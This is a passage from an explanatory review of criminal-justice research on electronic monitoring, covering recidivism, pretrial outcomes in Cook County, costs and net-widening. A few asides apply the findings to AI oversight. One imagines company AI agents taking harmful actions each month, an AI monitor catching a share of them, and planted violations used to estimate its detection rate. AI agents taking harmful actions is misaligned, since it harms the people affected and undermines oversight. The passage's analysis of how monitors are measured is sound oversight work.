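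Williams and Weatherburn (2022) later published a revised version under the same title in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. They report that, five years after sentencing, people given monitors were 22 percentage points less likely to have reoffended than if they had gone to prison. After ten years the gap was 11 points. Monitoring also cut the total number of offences over the ten years by 40%. The narrowing gap suggests that monitoring only delayed reoffending for some people.

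*Can we reduce the imprisonment rate without endangering public safety?*, a commentary by Williams and Weatherburn (2025) on their research, reports no difference in reoffending 6, 12 or 18 months after the sentences began. This seems at first to contradict the working paper, since it would be odd for a gap of zero at 18 months to become 16 points by 24 months.

Most of the discrepancy probably comes from when the counting starts. Suppose two people get six-month sentences on 1 January 2005, one in prison and one at home. The working paper counts each person's reoffending over 24 months of "free time", meaning time living in the community. This period runs from January 2005 to the end of 2006 for the person at home, and from release in July 2005 to mid-2007 for the prisoner.

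The later measure counts from the day of sentencing for both groups. Eighteen months after sentencing, the person on the monitor has been living at home for 18 months, while a prisoner who served six months has been out for only 12. The prisoner has had less time to reoffend, so prison looks better on this measure, especially early on. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, that effect takes time to outweigh the months they spent locked up.

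Both measures are legitimate. Comparing reoffending over equal periods of free time is the better test of whether prison or monitoring changes people. Counting from the day of sentence is more useful to a neighbour who wants to know how much crime to expect from now on, because it takes into account that people can't commit crimes in the community while they are in prison.

The change in when follow-up starts can't fully explain the difference between the two versions. Counting from the day of sentence should make monitoring's advantage look smaller, yet the published five-year effect is 22 points, up from 15 in the working paper. Williams and Weatherburn must have changed something else, such as the sample or the statistical model. The published figures deserve more weight, but the gap between the versions shows how much these estimates depend on the details of the analysis.

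Of these studies' findings, the six-month result comes closest to comparing conduct under monitoring with conduct under confinement. The median sentence was six months, so many of the prisoners were still in prison at that point, yet the monitored group apparently did no worse. It is hard to believe that there was no difference at all, because in the working paper 7.3% of monitored people reoffended while still serving their sentence, which prisoners had far less chance to do. There was probably a difference of a few percentage points that the method was too imprecise to detect.

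### France and Norway: monitors arrive court by court

France began with four pilot courts in October 2000 and let all its courts use monitors from January 2002, though most took much longer to start. Henneguelle and colleagues compared 457 people who served their whole sentence on a monitor with 2,370 prisoners, all with sentences of a year or less. Within five years, courts had reconvicted 66% of the former prisoners and 46% of the monitored group, a gap of 20 points. Adjusting for recorded characteristics reduced the gap to 8 or 9 points, and using the differences in when courts started monitoring reduced it to 6 or 7. Selection, rather than monitoring, therefore explained roughly two thirds of the raw gap.

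When choosing pilot courts, the government favoured places where judges and prison staff already liked the idea of electronic monitoring. If those places had also been better at rehabilitating people, the estimated effect of monitoring would have included that advantage. Henneguelle and colleagues checked whether reoffending had been lower in the early courts before monitors arrived and found no clear difference. Local crime trends were also similar. They also counted strictly, treating 26 people whose monitoring ended in prison as reoffenders, even though some had only broken the rules repeatedly.

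The benefits were largest for people who received home visits, had to work, or had been in prison before. France has since greatly expanded monitoring and made the supervision shorter and less intensive. Henneguelle and colleagues warn that monitoring may have become less effective.

Norway introduced electronic monitoring gradually between 2008 and 2011. *Better out than in?*, by Synøve Andersen and Kjetil Telle, used this rollout to estimate that monitoring reduced two-year recidivism by about 15% and prevented about 0.3 offences per person in the first year. The effect seemed strongest for people who had never been in prison or had not recently been unemployed, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

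The Norwegian result needs more caution than the French one. *Electronic monitoring and recidivism. Quasi-experimental evidence from Norway*, an earlier working paper by Andersen and Telle, warned that reoffending trends were already unstable before monitoring was introduced. It also reported signs that more people received qualifying sentences once monitoring was available, which could bias the estimate. If judges began giving short prison sentences, to be served at home, to people who would previously have received something milder, the group with qualifying sentences would include more lower-risk people, and its reoffending rate would fall even if monitoring had no effect.

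### Sweden: jobs and children as well as crime

On 1 January 1997, Sweden began allowing people across the country with prison sentences of up to three months to apply to serve them at home. Grenet, Grönqvist and Niknami (2024), in *The Effects of Electronic Monitoring on Offenders and their Families*, followed 80,986 people sentenced between 1992 and 1998. They measured how outcomes changed after the reform for people with sentences of up to three months, and subtracted the change over the same period for people with sentences of four to twelve months, who couldn't apply. If reoffending had fallen by three percentage points in the first group and two in the second, for example, they would have attributed one point to the reform. This difference-in-differences design assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the reform, and their trends before 1997 were similar.

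The reform cut reconviction within three years by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 63%, and rearrest by 2.9 points. These effects are much smaller than those in Argentina and Australia, partly because they are averaged over everyone who became eligible, including people who didn't apply or whom the authorities turned down. The reform therefore lowered the imprisonment rate in the short-sentence group by only about 30 points. Dividing 1.4 by 0.30, as in the example of the two judges, gives a reduction of about 4.7 points for people who went on a monitor. Williams and Weatherburn's commentary compares Sweden's "1–2 percentage points" with their own 22 without this adjustment, which makes the Swedish programme look less effective than it was.

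The effects on work were larger. Across everyone eligible, employment over the three years rose by 3.5 percentage points and average earnings by 22%. Per person monitored, employment rose by about 12 percentage points and earnings by about $4,500 a year.

Some of this is unsurprising, because prisoners can't hold ordinary jobs and people on monitors had to work, study or look for a job. In the programme's first year, people on monitors worked an average of 31.5 hours a week. But the gains continued in the second and third years, when nearly everyone in both groups was free. Grenet and colleagues found that about half the gain came from people moving to a new employer, and half from people without jobs finding one. They found no significant effect on staying with the same employer, so the gains don't seem to come from people keeping the jobs they already had. They suspect that it helps people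 to avoid a gap in their CV from time in prison, but they had no way to test this.

They also followed 12,530 children who were between 11 and 14 at the time of their parent's trial. The reform raised the share who finished compulsory school by about 3 percentage points and their earnings at age 25 by roughly 25%. The earnings gain is surprisingly large for a reform that spared some parents a few weeks in prison. Most of the other results for children, including arrests, were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction, and when researchers test many outcomes, one or two may appear large by chance. It is safer to conclude that having a monitored parent at home did not greatly harm the children. The reform had no clear effect on whether couples separated. The other parent's disposable income fell by about 5%, possibly because the family received less in benefits once the monitored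 parent earned more.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The results are hard to rank because researchers measured different things over different periods. The same fall, from 20% to 17%, can also be reported as a reduction of three percentage points or of 15%.

| Place | Period covered | Estimated reduction in reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | Almost 3 years after release, on average | 11 to 16 points (about half) |
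| New South Wales | 5 years after sentencing | 22 points |
| New South Wales | 10 years after sentencing | 11 points |
| Norway | 2 years | About 15% |
| France | 5 years after release or the start of monitoring | 6 to 7 points (9% to 11%) |
| Sweden | 3 years after trial | 4.7 points per person monitored (about 7%) |

Some of the variation is probably real. People imprisoned in Buenos Aires spent more than a year in dangerous conditions, while those in Sweden spent a few weeks in a well-run system and were released into a generous welfare state. People gain more from avoiding prison when the conditions are worse. But Sydney's large effect doesn't fit this pattern very well, and the margins of error are wide enough that some of the differences could be noise.

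### Why a review of 33 studies found no overall effect

In 2017 Belur and colleagues at University College London published a systematic review of electronic monitoring. *Electronic monitoring of offenders* (2017), the College of Policing's summary for police in England and Wales, reports that they found 33 studies, 17 of which had enough data to combine. Four of the 17 showed a statistically significant fall in reoffending, two showed a significant rise, and the other 11 showed no clear effect. Combined, the 17 studies showed a small decrease that could easily have been due to chance.

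This seems to conflict with the results from the five countries, but the review was mostly about a different comparison. It combined studies in which monitoring replaced prison with studies in which it was added to parole, probation or ordinary release. In the hypothetical county, there are 20 rearrests per 100 monitored people, 30 per 100 people after prison and 15 per 100 people who went free. A study comparing monitoring with prison there would find a 10-point reduction, and two studies comparing it with freedom would each find a 5-point increase. The average of the three is zero, even though monitoring made a difference in every study.

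Selection can also distort the two kinds of study in opposite directions. When monitoring replaces prison, it looks better than it is because the safest people tend to get it. It can look worse than it is when it is added to release, since officials may choose the people who worry them most. Di Tella and Schargrodsky give the example of a programme in Georgia that monitored violent offenders who would have been released anyway. These offenders reoffended about as often as violent offenders released without monitors, but if they were riskier to begin with, monitoring could have reduced their reoffending.

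A more recent British study, ADR UK's *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring*, reports a reconviction rate during the monitoring period of 17% for people on community orders with a tag and 22% for those without one. This is useful evidence about adding a tag to a community sentence, but it can't help a judge decide between a tag and prison. Averaging it with the Argentine result would be misleading because the two studies make different comparisons.

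The result also depends on how studies measure reoffending. The review found a significant reduction across the seven studies that counted reconviction or reimprisonment, but not across those that counted rearrests or parole violations. Monitoring detects more minor violations, so a study that counts violations can find an increase even if crime hasn't risen.

When the reviewers looked separately at the three studies that used monitoring instead of prison, they found a significant reduction in reoffending. Three studies isn't many, but the result agrees with newer evidence from Australia and Sweden that wasn't available at the time of the review.

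### People a judge was willing to send home

Outside Argentina, the sentences in these studies were short: up to three months in Sweden, a year in France and 18 months in Sydney. Someone given a monitor instead of a ten-year sentence would spend years at home when prison would have prevented most crimes against the public. Any improvement in their later behaviour would have to make up for the crimes they committed during those years, and none of the five studies provides evidence on whether it would.

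The evidence on violent offenders is also thin. New South Wales excluded them. In Sweden, more than half of the people on monitors were drunk drivers. Violent offenders made up 20% to 25%, mostly for less serious assaults, and seemed to benefit at least as much as others. Argentina monitored men accused of serious violence, but the evidence there comes from 386 people in one province.

All the estimates based on judges or rollouts describe borderline cases, like the 40 people in the example. The judges in Buenos Aires who used monitors gave them to fewer than 3% of their defendants. Successful programmes tend to expand beyond the group in which they succeeded. In Norway, 40% of unconditional prison sentences are now served entirely on a monitor, according to *When Punishment Begins at Home* (2026). The people added as a programme expands may be riskier than those Andersen and Telle studied,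 and monitoring could reduce their reoffending less or even increase it.

The studies also mostly measure what people did after custody ended, or over several years of which custody was a small part. That is a reasonable way to judge a sentence, but it provides less evidence about the period when the monitor is on, which matters most for an AI agent with access to live systems. The limited evidence on that period is less reassuring. In Argentina, 17% of the monitored men escaped. In Cook County, Rivera found more low-level misconduct before trial among people on monitors than among those in detention, although the monitored group reoffended less later. The studies don't measure general deterrence either, so they can't show whether a milder punishment encourages other people to commit crimes.

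Finally, a comparison with prison can't separate the benefits of monitoring from the harm done by prison. In Sydney and Sweden, people on monitors also got drug testing and treatment and were expected to work, any of which might have helped. In Buenos Aires they got only the bracelet, and reoffending still fell by about half. The bracelet may have kept them out of trouble, but they had also spent less time in a violent prison and might have done just as well at home without a bracelet.

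## Does an ankle monitor improve behaviour compared with ordinary release?

People awaiting trial turn up in court more reliably with an ankle monitor than without one. Whether the monitor also makes them commit fewer crimes is much less clear. In a large study from Chicago, monitored defendants faced more new criminal cases than they would have if judges had released them without a monitor. This was partly because the monitor gave them extra rules to break, and it may also have made ordinary crimes easier to detect.

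*Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera, 2022) compares monitoring with both jail and release in the same court, whereas the studies from Argentina, Australia and Europe compared it with custody. It uses 51,348 felony cases from July 2013 to December 2015 in Cook County's central bond court, which usually decides within a day of an arrest how the defendant will wait for trial. The results given here come from a draft, and the published version extends the sample to May 2017 (Rivera, 2025, *Supplemental Appendix*), so the final estimates may differ.

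### A middle option between release and jail

In 2013 the Cook County jail was overcrowded, and the court was in dispute with the sheriff, who ran the jail. That June the court introduced a bond that let defendants go home on an electronic monitor at no cost. Judges took to it quickly because it let them keep people out of jail while the sheriff took responsibility for anything that went wrong. It made up 29% of bonds over the next two and a half years.

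The monitor was a radio-frequency bracelet, and it came with house arrest. Defendants could leave home only at approved times, such as for a job or class, and generally needed approval two days ahead. They also agreed to let officers search their homes without a warrant, and having a gun or drugs there broke the conditions of release. Rivera therefore measures the combined effect of tracking, house arrest and searches, and cannot separate the effect of each.

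Rivera counts defendants as released if they left the sheriff's custody within seven days, and as jailed if they stayed longer. About 30% of the jailed group got out before their case ended, which is how some of them missed court or were arrested again. Moving the cut-off to three or 14 days makes little difference to the results.

In a wider set of 84,332 cases that includes misdemeanours, 18% of monitored defendants had a new case filed against them before trial, compared with 15% of released defendants and 11% of detained ones. But these groups were very different. Only 45% of the released defendants faced a felony charge, compared with 86% of the monitored ones, whose charges were mostly for drugs.

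### Seven judges and three outcomes

Rivera deals with this selection problem by comparing judges, much as the researchers in Argentina and Sydney did. One judge handled all the court's cases on any given day, and the judges' schedules varied with holidays and days off, so which judge a defendant got was nearly random. Defendants' recorded characteristics barely predicted it. Bond judges dealt with the same defendant again in only 0.2% of cases, so they had little opportunity to affect what happened in any other way.

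Having three options complicates the comparison. A stricter judge might move some people from release to a monitor and others from a monitor to jail, and the two changes could have opposite effects. To separate them, researchers need judges who are strict in different ways. Suppose three judges each see 100 similar defendants:

| | Released | Monitored | Jailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 40 | 20 | 40 |
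| Judge B | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Judge C | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Judges A and B release the same number of people. If their defendants' outcomes differ, the cause must be the ten people whom B monitored and A would have jailed. Judges B and C jail the same number, so comparing them isolates the ten whom C monitored and B would have released. (As before, this assumes that the judges would rank the defendants in the same order.)

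Cook County had only seven active bond judges, and they didn't fit this neat pattern. But they did disagree about types of defendant. One judge might be harsh on drug charges, another lenient, and a third inclined to order monitors. Rivera combined the judge's identity with the defendant's charges, record and other characteristics to get many more comparisons than seven judges alone would allow. This method relies more heavily on assumptions. Informal tests of whether it separates the two comparisons showed small violations, so Rivera interprets the results cautiously.

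### What the monitor changed

The estimates below are for people whose treatment depended on which judge they got. Each is a difference in percentage points.

| Outcome | Monitor compared with release | Monitor compared with jail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a court date | 5.5 lower | 7 higher |
| Picked up a new case before trial | 7.1 higher | 16 higher |
| Received a sentence of incarceration | No clear difference | 4.9 lower |

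The clearest benefit of monitoring over release is in court attendance. About 12% of released defendants missed a court date, and monitoring reduced that by 5.5 percentage points, or nearly half. This may be mainly because people wearing an ankle monitor are less likely to forget their court case, rather than because it stops them from running away. Rivera points to research in which text-message reminders, which cost much less than house arrest, also greatly reduced missed appearances.

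New cases, however, rose by 7.1 percentage points from about 17%. Charges for violating the bond or for "escape" rose by 4 points, and low-level charges, meaning drug crimes and anything below a felony, rose by 3.5. Serious charges rose by 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. These increases add up to more than 7.1 because one case can include several kinds of charge. The total cost to society of the crimes charged, which counts a robbery far more heavily than a minor drug offence, fell slightly if it changed at all.

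The comparison with jail is less surprising. People in jail have little chance to commit crimes or miss court, so monitored defendants were bound to do worse on both before trial. New cases rose for every kind of charge, including serious ones. But monitored defendants were less likely to be sentenced to incarceration. One plausible reason is that people in jail are in a weak position to bargain. In this court 93% of guilty outcomes came from a plea, and a person who has already spent weeks in jail may accept a bad offer to end the case.

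Whether monitoring reduced crime in the longer run, compared with jail, depends on the measure. The number of cases after trial barely changed. The estimated cost of all new crimes over four years fell by $40,000 per defendant if each murder is valued at its full estimated cost of nearly $8 million, but by only $71 if a murder is valued at about $400,000. A few murder charges therefore account for almost all of the estimated reduction, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

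### Arrests are crimes multiplied by the chance of detection

It is tempting to read the 7.1-point rise as proof that monitors make people behave worse than release does. But a monitor can also change how many crimes reach the court record, since the sheriff knows where the defendant lives and can search the house. Rivera writes the relationship as

*a* = *c* × *p*

where *a* is the number of arrests, *c* is the number of crimes people commit, and *p* is the chance that the police detect any one of them.

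Suppose a group of released defendants commits 20 crimes and the police detect 40% of them, making 8 arrests. With monitors, the same group commits 15 crimes, but the police detect 70% of them, making 10.5 arrests on average. Arrests rise by almost a third even though crime falls by a quarter.

Arrests will also fall only if people respond strongly enough to the higher risk of getting caught. With detection at 70%, arrests in the example drop below 8 only if the group commits fewer than about 11.4 crimes (8 ÷ 0.7), so crime would have to fall by about 43%.

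Economists express this with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing for each 1% increase in another. The elasticity of crime with respect to detection, *ε*, is normally negative, because a higher chance of detection should mean less crime. When *p* rises by 1%, crime changes by *ε* per cent, and arrests change by the sum of the two, 1 + *ε* per cent. Arrests therefore fall only if *ε* is below −1. If *ε* is between −1 and 0, monitoring reduces crime but increases arrests. In the example, *ε* is about −0.5, with each change measured against the midpoint between the old and new values.

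A city could reasonably want or reject this outcome. Fewer people become victims of crime, but more people are arrested, prosecuted and perhaps jailed, all of which costs money.

The formula can't explain the rise in violation charges. These are technical violations, which exist only because of the monitor's rules, so there were no previously undetected ones for the monitor to reveal. Of the new cases against monitored defendants, 22% included a violation charge, and a little over half of those included no other charge, so about one new case in eight involved only rule-breaking. If the people in the judge comparison were typical, such cases would account for 2 or 3 of the 7.1 points, and the rest would involve at least one charge for an ordinary crime.

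AI developers face the same problem when they count incidents. Suppose a company's agents take 20 harmful actions a month and staff notice 8. The company installs an AI monitor that catches 70%, and for whatever reason the harmful actions fall to 15. The number in the incident log rises from 8 to 10 or 11, so a manager who reads only the log will think the agents have got worse. Unlike a sheriff, the company can plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 35 out of 50, *p* is about 0.7, and 21 genuine flags would imply about 30 real incidents. This works only if the planted violations are as hard to spot as the real ones. OpenAI conceded that its sabotage test was easier than real work, so an estimate of *p* from such a test would probably be too high and the estimate of real incidents too low.

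### The average defendant and the borderline defendant

Rivera also reports estimates from a second method, in which monitoring looks better than release at preventing minor crime. For the average defendant, monitoring reduces the chance of a new low-level charge by 3 percentage points, whereas the first method gave an increase of 3.5. The results differ because the two methods measure the behaviour of different groups of defendants.

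The first method covers only people about whom the judges disagreed, while the second is meant to estimate the effect for everyone. It ranks defendants by how reluctant judges seem to be to release them for reasons that aren't on file. A lenient judge releases all but the most worrying people, so comparing two lenient judges shows how a monitor affects defendants near the worrying end of the ranking. Comparing two strict judges shows how it affects defendants nearer the safe end. Rivera estimates the effect along the ranking, fits a smooth curve to the estimates, and takes the average.

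Suppose, for example, that monitoring raises the share of people with a new low-level charge by 4 points among the half of defendants who worry judges most, and lowers it by 10 points among the other half. The average effect is a fall of 3 points. But if nearly all the disagreement between judges is about the first half, the judge comparison will show a rise of close to 4 points. Both figures are correct, but a county that plans to put monitors on everybody needs the average effect, while one that wants to know what happens when its judges become slightly stricter needs the judge comparison.

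In the real data, the effect on new cases did run in this direction, from an increase among the defendants judges least wanted to release towards a decrease among those they were happiest to release. Here are both sets of results for the comparison with release, in percentage points, along with a third estimate for people whom judges actually released:

| Outcome | People whose treatment depended on the judge | Average defendant | People judges released |
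| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a court date | 5.5 lower | 9.8 lower | 5.8 lower |
| New low-level charge | 3.5 higher | 3 lower | 1.8 lower (not significant) |
| New violation charge | 4 higher | 3.2 higher | 1.4 higher |

The findings that monitors improve court attendance and lead to violation charges hold throughout. Serious charges don't change significantly under either method. The fall in low-level charges is much less certain, because it is statistically significant only by a loose standard and depends on assumptions about the shape of the curve. The "average defendant" is also an average over only the middle of the ranking, from about the 25th percentile to the 77th, because judges agree too much about the people at either end to allow a comparison.

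The gap between the two methods' estimates is another reason to be careful with the second. Compared with jail, monitoring reduces the chance of a sentence of incarceration by 4.9 percentage points in the judge comparison and by 29 points in the average-defendant estimate. Effects can vary between people, but this gap is very large. Rivera says these estimates "range widely" and puts more weight on their direction than on their size.

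### How strongly people respond to detection

Nobody knows what share of defendants' crimes the police detect, with or without a monitor, so Rivera can't calculate *ε* directly and instead tries a range of plausible values. FBI figures provide a rough guide. In 2017 the police solved over 40% of violent crimes but just under 20% of property crimes. Rivera assumes slightly higher rates for people on release, since the court knows who they are and has recently been in contact with them.

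Low-level crime seems to respond strongly under the average-defendant estimates, with *ε* below −1, but weakly under the judge comparison. For serious crime, none of the estimates rules out a weak response. The true responses are probably weaker than these calculations suggest, because they attribute the monitor's whole effect on crime to detection, and some people will have avoided crime simply because they were stuck at home.

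Minor crime is plausibly easier to deter. A person can put off buying drugs until the bracelet comes off, while someone in a violent rage probably isn't thinking about getting caught. The data can't confirm this explanation, and serious charges are so rare that even a sample this large could miss a moderate effect on them.

### Better results in Florida

A Florida study funded by the US National Institute of Justice was much more favourable to monitors. It compared people on electronic monitoring with people under other forms of community supervision, and found that monitoring lowered the risk of failure by 31%. Failure meant that supervision ended because of a new crime, a broken rule or running away. If 30 in every 100 people would otherwise have failed, a reduction of that size would bring the number down to about 21.

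This seems to conflict with a rise in new cases in Chicago, but differences between the studies could explain it. The Florida comparison group already had a supervising officer and a list of rules, so a monitor added less to what people could get in trouble for than it did in Cook County, where the alternative was to go home and come back for court. The people in Florida were also under supervision for crimes that a court had already dealt with, while the Chicago defendants were awaiting trial and spent only a few months on the monitor.

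The Florida researchers also couldn't rely on random assignment of cases to judges. They matched monitored and unmonitored people on their records, so the selection problem remains and could have made the 31% too high or too low. Cook County's estimates are stronger evidence about cause and effect, although they come from one county and a strict form of house arrest. The Florida result is still a reason not to assume that monitors always lead to more recorded trouble than ordinary supervision does.

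### Is the monitor worth its cost?

Rivera estimates how much crime monitoring prevents by working backwards through the arrest formula, dividing the value of crime charged by the share of crime detected. If a released defendant faces charges for $1,000 worth of crime and the police detect half of all crime, the real total is $2,000. If a monitored defendant faces the same charges and the monitor detects everything, the real total is $1,000, so monitoring has prevented $1,000 of crime. If the monitor also detects only half, the real total is still $2,000 and monitoring has prevented nothing.

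Rivera first assumes that monitoring detects every crime and ordinary release detects half, the assumptions most generous to monitoring. The estimated saving is then almost $25,000 for the average defendant. But many charges never lead to a guilty finding, and counting only those that do reduces the saving to less than $10,000, or less than $7,500 for people whom judges released. Using the lower value for murder reduces these figures to less than $4,000 and less than $3,000. Monitoring costs about $1,500 for a typical 100 days.

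On those figures, monitoring might still just about pay for itself. But they leave out anything that happens after trial, as well as the cost of punishing people for breaking the monitor's rules. In an appendix, Rivera prices a bond violation or an escape charge at $1,819. That covers $79 for public services, $1,228 for courts and punishment, and $512 for the work the defendant misses, but includes no harm to a victim.

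A fuller tally includes sentencing, missed court dates and crime in the three years after trial. It is based on the assumption that police detect 30% of crime by released people and 60% by monitored people. With the lower value for murder, monitoring prevents $8,000 to $12,000 of crime before trial but adds about $10,000 afterwards. It isn't clear why monitored people would later commit more crime than released people. Monitoring may disrupt their lives in some lasting way, or the estimates may just be weak, since the judges' decisions had little detectable effect on what happened after trial. For people whom judges would otherwise have released, the estimated net loss from monitoring is about $2,500 per person with the lower value for murder and $6,000 with the full value, but the margins of error are wide enough to include large savings.

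The case for monitoring is much clearer when the alternative is jail. At the time of the study, a day in jail cost roughly $150 and a day on the monitor about $15. A jail doesn't save the full cost of a cell when one person leaves, but even allowing for that, replacing jail with a monitor saves more than $7,000 per defendant before counting any effect on crime. Once crime is counted, using the lower murder value, the estimates rule out net savings of less than $4,500. The calculation leaves out lost jobs, damaged health and strain on families. Including them would probably make jail look even worse, and would count against monitoring when the alternative is release.

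Rivera concludes that monitoring is probably an adequate substitute for jail, but that it is unclear whether monitoring prevents enough serious crime to justify using it on people who could have been released without it. In an interview for Arnold Ventures' *Analyzing the Effects of Electronic Pretrial Monitoring*, Rivera declined to say definitively whether monitoring is better than release. The case for monitoring is weaker for lower-risk defendants. When Rivera added cases that were mostly misdemeanours to the sample, monitoring looked worse compared with both jail and release, although that test didn't adjust for the differences between people facing minor and serious charges.

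## Does monitoring replace confinement, or bring more under supervision?

Monitoring does both, in proportions that vary a lot between programmes. Programmes that take only people sentenced to prison tend to replace prison. When a judge can add a monitor to probation or pretrial release, many of those monitored would probably have stayed out of custody anyway. The proportions matter because the case for monitoring is much stronger when the alternative is custody.

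### Where the idea comes from

The idea of net-widening is older than the ankle monitor. In the 1960s and 1970s, reformers in Britain and the United States hoped to empty prisons and reformatories by dealing with offenders in the community, through hostels, treatment programmes and schemes that diverted people before trial. Cohen (1979), in *The Punitive City*, argued that these schemes had mostly increased intervention in the lives of people already in the system, and had probably also increased the number of people who entered it. He called the first effect "thinning the mesh" and the second "widening the net".

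Research on electronic monitoring generally uses "net-widening" both for supervising more people and for supervising the same people more closely. The net becomes wider when a teenager has to attend a programme for something the police would once have let off with a warning. If a probationer who used to see an officer once a month now also wears a tag, the supervision is closer, which is described as a thinner mesh.

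One of Cohen's examples is the halfway house. Some residents were on their way out of prison, while others had never been to prison but were sent to the house because a court considered their cases too serious for them to stay at home. The same house sometimes held both groups, under different rules. The number of residents therefore couldn't show how many people the house had kept out of prison, and the number of ankle monitors in use has the same limitation.

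Cohen described the article as "classification and projection, rather than explanation", so it is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for showing what any particular programme does. Electronic monitoring arrived a few years later. *Electronic Monitoring in Canada* (Bonta, Wallace-Capretta and Rooney, 1999) dates the first report of a court using it to 1984, when a New Mexico judge, apparently inspired by a Spider-Man cartoon, had a device put on an offender's ankle.

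### How many cells does a monitor empty?

To prove or disprove net-widening, researchers need to know the share, *s*, of monitored people who would otherwise have been in custody. In the hypothetical county at the start, *s* determined whether monitors reduced rearrests. It also helps determine whether monitors reduce the number of people locked up.

Some monitored people end up in custody after all, because they commit a new crime or break a rule. Let *v* be the share of all monitored people whom the authorities return to custody. For 1,000 monitored people, the number of places freed is

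1,000 × (*s* − *v*)

Custody falls only if *s* is greater than *v*. Suppose *v* is 15%:

| | *s* = 40% | *s* = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would have been in custody without monitors | 400 | 100 |
| Return to custody from monitoring | 150 | 150 |
| Change in custody | 250 fewer | 50 more |
| Would have been free or under lighter supervision | 600 | 900 |

With *s* at 10%, a programme meant to reduce imprisonment increases it by 50 places. With *s* at 40%, it frees 250 places but also puts monitors on 600 people who would not have been in custody. A programme can therefore reduce imprisonment while bringing more people under supervision.

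This calculation assumes that every stay in custody is equally long. If a monitor replaces *D* days in custody and each return lasts *R* days, the programme reduces total days in custody only when *s* × *D* is greater than *v* × *R*. If the monitor replaces six months in prison, each return lasts two months and *v* is 15%, *s* only has to exceed 5%. With the same *v*, if the monitor replaces one week in jail and each return lasts four weeks, *s* has to exceed 60%. Monitors are therefore least likely to reduce custody when they replace very short stays.

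Comparing judges is one way to estimate *s*. In the earlier three-judge example, Judge C monitored 20 more defendants than Judge A. Judge A would have jailed ten of those 20 and released the other ten, so *s* for the group is 50%. Few programmes publish anything like this, and most report only how many people are wearing a device.

### What the national counts show

The United States has no official count of people on monitors. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation, surveyed 11 companies that supplied nearly all the devices. It found that the number of people on monitors in the criminal justice system rose from about 53,000 in 2005 to more than 125,000 in October 2015.

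Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler (2024), in *People on Electronic Monitoring*, made a newer estimate for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy group. They surveyed government agencies instead of companies, partly because many small companies had entered the market since Pew's survey. They contacted federal agencies, all 50 states and 802 counties, including every urban county in the large metropolitan areas and a random fifth of most others. Of the randomly chosen counties, 57% supplied data, so each one that did stands for about nine counties in the estimate. The estimate will be wrong if the counties that didn't reply use monitors much more or less than those that did. Some counties also send people straight to private companies and have no figures of their own.

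By this count, 150,700 adults were on monitors in the criminal justice system on a single day in June 2021, and another 103,900 in the immigration system. The number in the immigration system more than tripled over the next year, which probably brought the total to nearly half a million.

The two counts are not fully consistent. Zhang and colleagues put the criminal justice figure for June 2015 at 109,100, well below the number Pew found four months later. The number clearly rose, but the near-tripling from Pew's 2005 figure to Vera's 2021 figure is only approximate.

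The rise doesn't prove that monitoring brought more people under supervision, because the count would have gone up by the same amount if every additional monitored person had come out of prison. A fall in imprisonment doesn't prove that monitors replaced prison either. The number of people in American prisons and jails fell from 2.1 million in 2019 to 1.8 million in 2022, largely because of the pandemic. The number on monitors in the criminal justice system rose by about 28,000 between 2019 and 2021. Even if all 28,000 would otherwise have been locked up, monitors would explain less than a tenth of the fall.

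Local figures point in every direction. Zhang and colleagues give single-day counts for these three cities:

| City | Period | People on monitors | People in jail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 2020 to 2021 | 594 to 783 | 1,762 to 1,517 |
| Detroit | 2020 to 2021 | 1,236 to 1,746 | 749 to 1,195 |
| Portland, Oregon | 2019 to 2020 | 106 to 47 | 1,072 to 674 |

In Austin, monitoring seems to have replaced jail, although the jail population fell by 245 while the number of people on monitors rose by only 189, so something else must also have been reducing the jail population. In Detroit, both numbers rose. That could be net-widening, or the jail could have been refilling after the first year of the pandemic and might have refilled faster without monitors. Portland is the most informative of the three because it reduced its jail population without putting more people on monitors. Its district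 attorney cut arrests and released more people early or before trial, and the agency that ran the monitors limited new ones to nine a month.

The immigration figures are much harder to explain as replacement. In November 2022, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was monitoring about 340,000 people and detaining about 30,000, down from about 55,000 detained in August 2019. Returning to the 2019 detention level would have made room for 25,000 of the monitored people, or about 7% of them. *s* could be higher than 7%, since ICE could have found more space and people may spend less time in detention than on a monitor. But most of the 340,000 can't have been monitored instead of detained. Nearly four in five of them reported through a phone app, which requires no ankle device.

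### Canada: inferring net-widening from reoffending

In a mid-1990s study of monitoring in British Columbia, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, Bonta and colleagues compared 262 men on monitors with 240 prisoners and 30 probationers. Within a year, courts had reconvicted 26.7% of the monitored men, 37.9% of the prisoners and 33.3% of the probationers. But the monitored men had scored lower on a questionnaire that predicts reoffending. Adjusted for those scores, the rates were 27% for the monitored men and 31% for the probationers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

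They concluded that monitoring tends to widen the net, since ordinary probation had much the same results and was less intrusive. In the abstract of the journal version, *Can Electronic Monitoring Make a Difference?*, Bonta, Wallace-Capretta and Rooney (2000) stated without qualification that monitoring "had a net-widening effect".

That conclusion is too strong, because after the same adjustment the monitored men also reoffended about as often as the prisoners. By the same reasoning, they could all have come from prison. Similar reoffending rates suggest that the monitor didn't change behaviour much, but they don't show which sentence it replaced. The comparison with probation also depends on only 30 men.

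The evidence on how people were selected for monitoring is more useful. In Saskatchewan, judges could order intensive probation with or without a monitor. The group without monitors had higher risk scores, and nearly 30% of the monitored group counted as low risk. The monitored group should have scored higher if judges had been reserving monitors for people who were likely to go to prison. Aboriginal people and women on monitors were exceptions. They scored higher than the other participants, and Bonta and colleagues thought that many of them would otherwise have been imprisoned.

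In Newfoundland, by contrast, Bonta and colleagues found no significant net-widening. The programme took moderate-risk men out of the local prison, while the lowest-risk prisoners got temporary leave without a monitor. More than half the participants scored as medium or high risk. British Columbia's programme also drew on prisoners, but only non-violent ones who posed minimal risk and had no more than four months left to serve. Its participants wore the device for an average of 37 days.

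Even people who go straight from jail to monitoring might otherwise have soon been released without it. Bonta and colleagues cite a programme in Kentucky where some people in jail turned down monitoring because they knew overcrowding would soon get them released anyway.

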